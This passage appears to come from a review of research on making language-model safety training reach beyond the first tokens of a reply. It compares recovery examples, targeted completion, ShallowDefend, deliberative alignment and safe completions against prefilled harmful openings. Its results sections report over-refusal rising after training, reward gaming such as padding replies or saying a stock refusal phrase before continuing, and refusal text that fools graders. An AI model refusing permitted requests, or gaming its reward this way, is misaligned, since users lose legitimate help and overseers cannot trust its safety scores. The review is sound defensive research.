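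| Training | Harm from the start, 25 | Harm from the start, 100 | Harm later on, 25 | Harm later on, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Recovery examples | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Hardest partial replies | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Each method did best on the kind of partial reply it had trained on. When the harm came at the start, training on the hardest cases was no better than training on recovery examples, and in Gemma 2 9B it was somewhat worse, at 13.8 percent against 7.1 percent after 25 harmful tokens. It is also unclear whether the gain came from searching for the hardest cases, because the method also varies where the harm begins. Picking partial replies at random might have achieved much of the same gain.

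These rates again come from a search for stock refusal phrases, so a reply that says "I cannot" and then resumes the instructions would count as a refusal. Lyu and colleagues also tested the Llama model with HarmBench, using the benchmark's own evaluation. On 200 harmful requests with optimised text added, the rate of harmful replies fell from 34.5 to 2.5 percent. This is better evidence, but it doesn't show an advantage over recovery examples because the comparison is with the original chat model. They report no scores for usefulness, although half of the training weight went to ordinary instructions.

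### Pushing the later tokens away from the base model

Bach and colleagues don't specify what the model should say after a harmful opening. Their method, targeted completion, looks for tokens that the base model still prefers more strongly than the chat model does, and pushes their scores down. At each position in a harmful answer, let $M$ be the 100 tokens with the largest gap. The loss adds a penalty on their scores $z_v$ to an ordinary distillation loss, which trains the model to match the predictions of a teacher:

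$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distil}}+c\sum_{v\in M}z_v^2,\qquad z_{\mathrm{teacher}}=1.2\,z_{\mathrm{chat}}-0.2\,z_{\mathrm{base}}$$

The teacher exaggerates the changes that safety training made. If a token scores 5 in the base model and 3 in the chat model, the teacher gives it 2.6. The squared penalty is an odd choice because it pulls scores towards zero, which lowers positive scores but raises negative ones.

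The researchers used 330 pairs from HEx-PHI for the penalty and school mathematics problems for the distillation. They then tested the models on AdvBench requests with a prefilled harmful opening. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses and the accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0 | 0.5 | 45.0 | 44.3 |
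| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1 | 14.8 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.9 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.1 | 16.4 | 73.0 | 72.7 |

The paper's introduction gives a reduction of 96 to 98 percent across model families, but only Llama 2 reaches that range. The reductions for the other three models are 84, 48 and 83 percent, which are still large for a method that leaves general knowledge intact.

Bach and colleagues compared targeted completion with recovery examples on only one model, Llama 2, and found no clear advantage for targeted completion, with 0.5 percent harmful responses against 0.8 percent for recovery examples. Targeted completion also has limits as a repair. In a model that had lost safety through fine-tuning, it cut harmful continuations from 78.4 to 44.5 percent, about the same as the 47.4 percent before that fine-tuning.

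Making the tokens in $M$ less likely makes a model safer, even though they are mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. One clue to this surprising result is that, after the training, Qwen3 often did more than insert a stock apology. Of its 384 replies to the test requests, 15 were safe before the training and 321 after, and the number of safe replies that explicitly reasoned about safety rose from 9 to 196. The mathematics problems might have encouraged some of this reasoning, however, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of making the tokens less likely.

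### Keeping the decision early

*ShallowDefend* starts from the premise that a few early tokens largely determine a reply. The model begins with a written assessment of what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, rather than an apology, and then complies or refuses. The researchers designed this method for conversations in which a user spreads a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless.

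They train the model with GRPO on complete conversations, half of them harmful, and reward only the last turn. Because they know in advance which conversations are harmful, the reward can be a simple rule:

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the decision is correct and the reply is not empty}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The second condition blocks a shortcut in which a model could earn full marks by writing "refuse" and nothing else. The researchers also had to limit the length of each turn, because with a limit on the whole conversation instead, the model learned to pad its replies to the easy early messages until it had no room left for the difficult ones.

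In a second version, a safety classifier scores the reply itself, and the model can also redirect the user to something safe. The table gives the average percentage of safe replies on five multi-turn tests, and the percentage of harmless requests refused on two over-refusal tests, XSTest and XSB.

| Model and training | Safe replies | Refused, XSTest | Refused, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
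| Llama, instructions only | 66.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama, rule as reward | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Llama, classifier as reward | 92.9 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3, instructions only | 71.8 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3, rule as reward | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3, classifier as reward | 87.6 | 16.8 | 42.6 |

Asking the models for an assessment and a decision made them safer even before training, and training added much more. But the trained models also refused 1.7 to 3.7 times as many harmless requests as the originals, though the paper calls their over-refusal only "somewhat higher". The harmless training conversations came from an ordinary chat dataset, which presumably contains few requests that sound dangerous, so the reward probably did little to discourage the models from refusing harmless requests of that kind.

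The decision mattered more for safety than the assessment. Removing the decision line from the Llama model reduced safety on every test, and on conversations written by human testers, the model became less safe than the original. Removing the assessment did much less harm to safety and mainly increased over-refusal. The written judgement of intent seems to help the model decide which requests to refuse, while committing to an answer is mainly what makes it follow through.

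The protection weakens after the decision to refuse. When the reply already contained both that decision and some harmful text, the trained Llama model held up better than the untrained one, though its safety declined gradually as the harmful text got longer. In Qwen3, training made little difference unless there was only a little harmful text. The researchers treat this case as outside their aims because they assume that users control only their own messages. That assumption is reasonable for a chat product that doesn't let users write part of the reply, but much less so for an open model.

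### Rewarding reasons and useful answers

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024 and used it for its o1 and o3 reasoning models. It changes the supervised data so that the model learns reasons along with refusals. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, developers add the relevant part of the safety policy to a request, and a reasoning model uses it to write out its reasoning and an answer. A second model with access to the policy filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the requests and train on the remaining examples. For the burglary request, the model would learn to recall that the policy forbids help with break-ins, and then to decline. After this supervised stage, the developers train the model further with reinforcement learning.

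This makes the model's output begin with many tokens of reasoning, which vary from request to request, instead of a stock apology. But the model is still trained by imitation, so it could learn to recite policy without using it.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used a form of deliberative alignment to train six small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using seven reasoning models as teachers. The student models learned to reason about safety but often still gave unsafe answers. They had learned a tendency to refuse but did not apply it consistently. When the researchers drew eight replies to each harmful request, a large share of the requests that had received an unsafe reply on a single try got a safe one more than half the time.

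Unsafe replies also had a lower average KL divergence between the student before and after training, which the researchers take as a sign that the unsafe behaviour remains from before training. This is suggestive, but one would expect it anyway, because training mostly taught the students to refuse and the replies that don't refuse will tend to be the ones it changed least.

Their remedy is to draw eight replies and keep the one whose internal representation differs most from the original student's. This reduced successful attacks by an average of 28 to 35 percent on three benchmarks. It also cut scores by 7.6 percent on school mathematics and 11.4 percent on MMLU, which is more than the "minimal loss" in the paper's abstract suggests. The small students and their open teachers differ greatly from o1 and o3, so these results are better evidence about low-cost copies of the method than about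 OpenAI's own models.

Yuan and colleagues found a different weakness in o3. They gave it two versions of a technical question whose answer could be used legitimately or dangerously. Both versions asked for the same details, but one sounded slightly more suspicious. The model answered the less suspicious version in full and gave the other a bare refusal. It cited the policy correctly in its reasoning before the refusal. At least in this pair, reasoning about the policy didn't stop the wording from deciding the outcome.

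In safe-completion training, which OpenAI adopted for GPT-5 in 2025, graders check whether the output is safe and how much it helps, rather than whether the model was right to refuse. In the supervised examples, the model answers in full, gives general guidance without operational detail, or declines with a reason and an alternative. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to judge replies by whether they would make harm materially easier. The new policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but a user who states a clear intent to do harm should get a refusal even for general information.

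Minor violations lower the safety score without reducing it to 0, which moves the harm horizon later. For example, if the model has given one detail too many about locks and stops there, it might score 0.6 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If it goes on to full burglary instructions, the reward is 0. An all-or-nothing safety score would make the reward 0 in both cases, so the model would have no reason to stop. The model also gets more practice at stopping, because many good replies now begin by helping and then have to stay within limits.

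To test the approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They gave both versions about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and graded four replies to each prompt. The version trained to give safe completions was safer on requests with both good and bad uses, and about as safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones. The researchers also report that its remaining mistakes were less severe and its replies more helpful.

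The gain on ambiguous requests is the most relevant, because guessing intent from wording works worst on them. The helpfulness result is harder to interpret, because the researchers averaged only over safe replies, and the two versions' averages can therefore cover different sets of requests.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to explain and offer alternatives, though its own method keeps the refusal and steers the model to write it more constructively.

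### Stock phrases further into the reply

Rewarding refusal words later in a reply can teach the model a new shortcut, which is to say its stock phrase at more positions. Young's penalty is the most vulnerable to this. Its examples of recovery tokens include "I", so a reply that continues "I would start with the back door" counts as a recovery. The main tests by Lyu and colleagues have the same weakness because they look only for refusal phrases.

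In Qi's base models, a refusal phrase usually led to a real refusal, but nothing harmful came before the phrase. In *ShallowDefend*, harmful text after a decision to refuse quickly erased most of the untrained models' safety, so an earlier decision to refuse offers limited protection against harmful text that follows.

Recovery examples are better at discouraging a model from saying "I cannot" and then returning to the instructions, because their loss covers the whole refusal. Qi and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge whether the output was harmful instead of searching for phrases. A language model can misjudge a reply, but the drop from 57.0 to 4.5 percent is too large to dismiss as a change in wording alone. Safe completions also avoid the problem if the grader judges the content correctly, because a refusal phrase then earns no reward by itself. If a refusal sentence can fool the grader,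 as it fooled the classifiers tested by Feng and colleagues, the model can still learn the shortcut.

Making a model recover more often can also make it break off harmless replies. Suppose a model has a one in ten thousand chance per token of breaking off a harmless answer. It would break off about 3 percent of 300-token answers. If a shift of 3 in the log-odds applied fully to harmless text, that would rise to about 45 percent. Training on ordinary instructions at the same time is meant to prevent this, and the small change in Qi and colleagues' AlpacaEval score suggests it mostly worked for ordinary requests.

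It doesn't follow that the model has become better at telling which requests are harmful. Xue and colleagues found that over-refusal rose after training on recovery examples, and *ShallowDefend* reports a similar rise. Both results are what one would expect if deeper training left the cue shortcut in place or made it stronger. Defenders of deeper training can fairly answer that it was meant to fix a different fault. Matched harmless examples, contrastive training, rationale-only data and *DeShortcut-Align* all target the wording of requests, while competing rewards target the link between reasoning and answer. Developers could combine any of these with recovery examples.

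A good test of such a combination would use pairs of requests, like those from the burglar and the locked-out homeowner, and start both replies with "Sure, here is how". A judge would read each reply to the end. A model with neither shortcut would stop partway and refuse the burglar, but finish the instructions for the homeowner.
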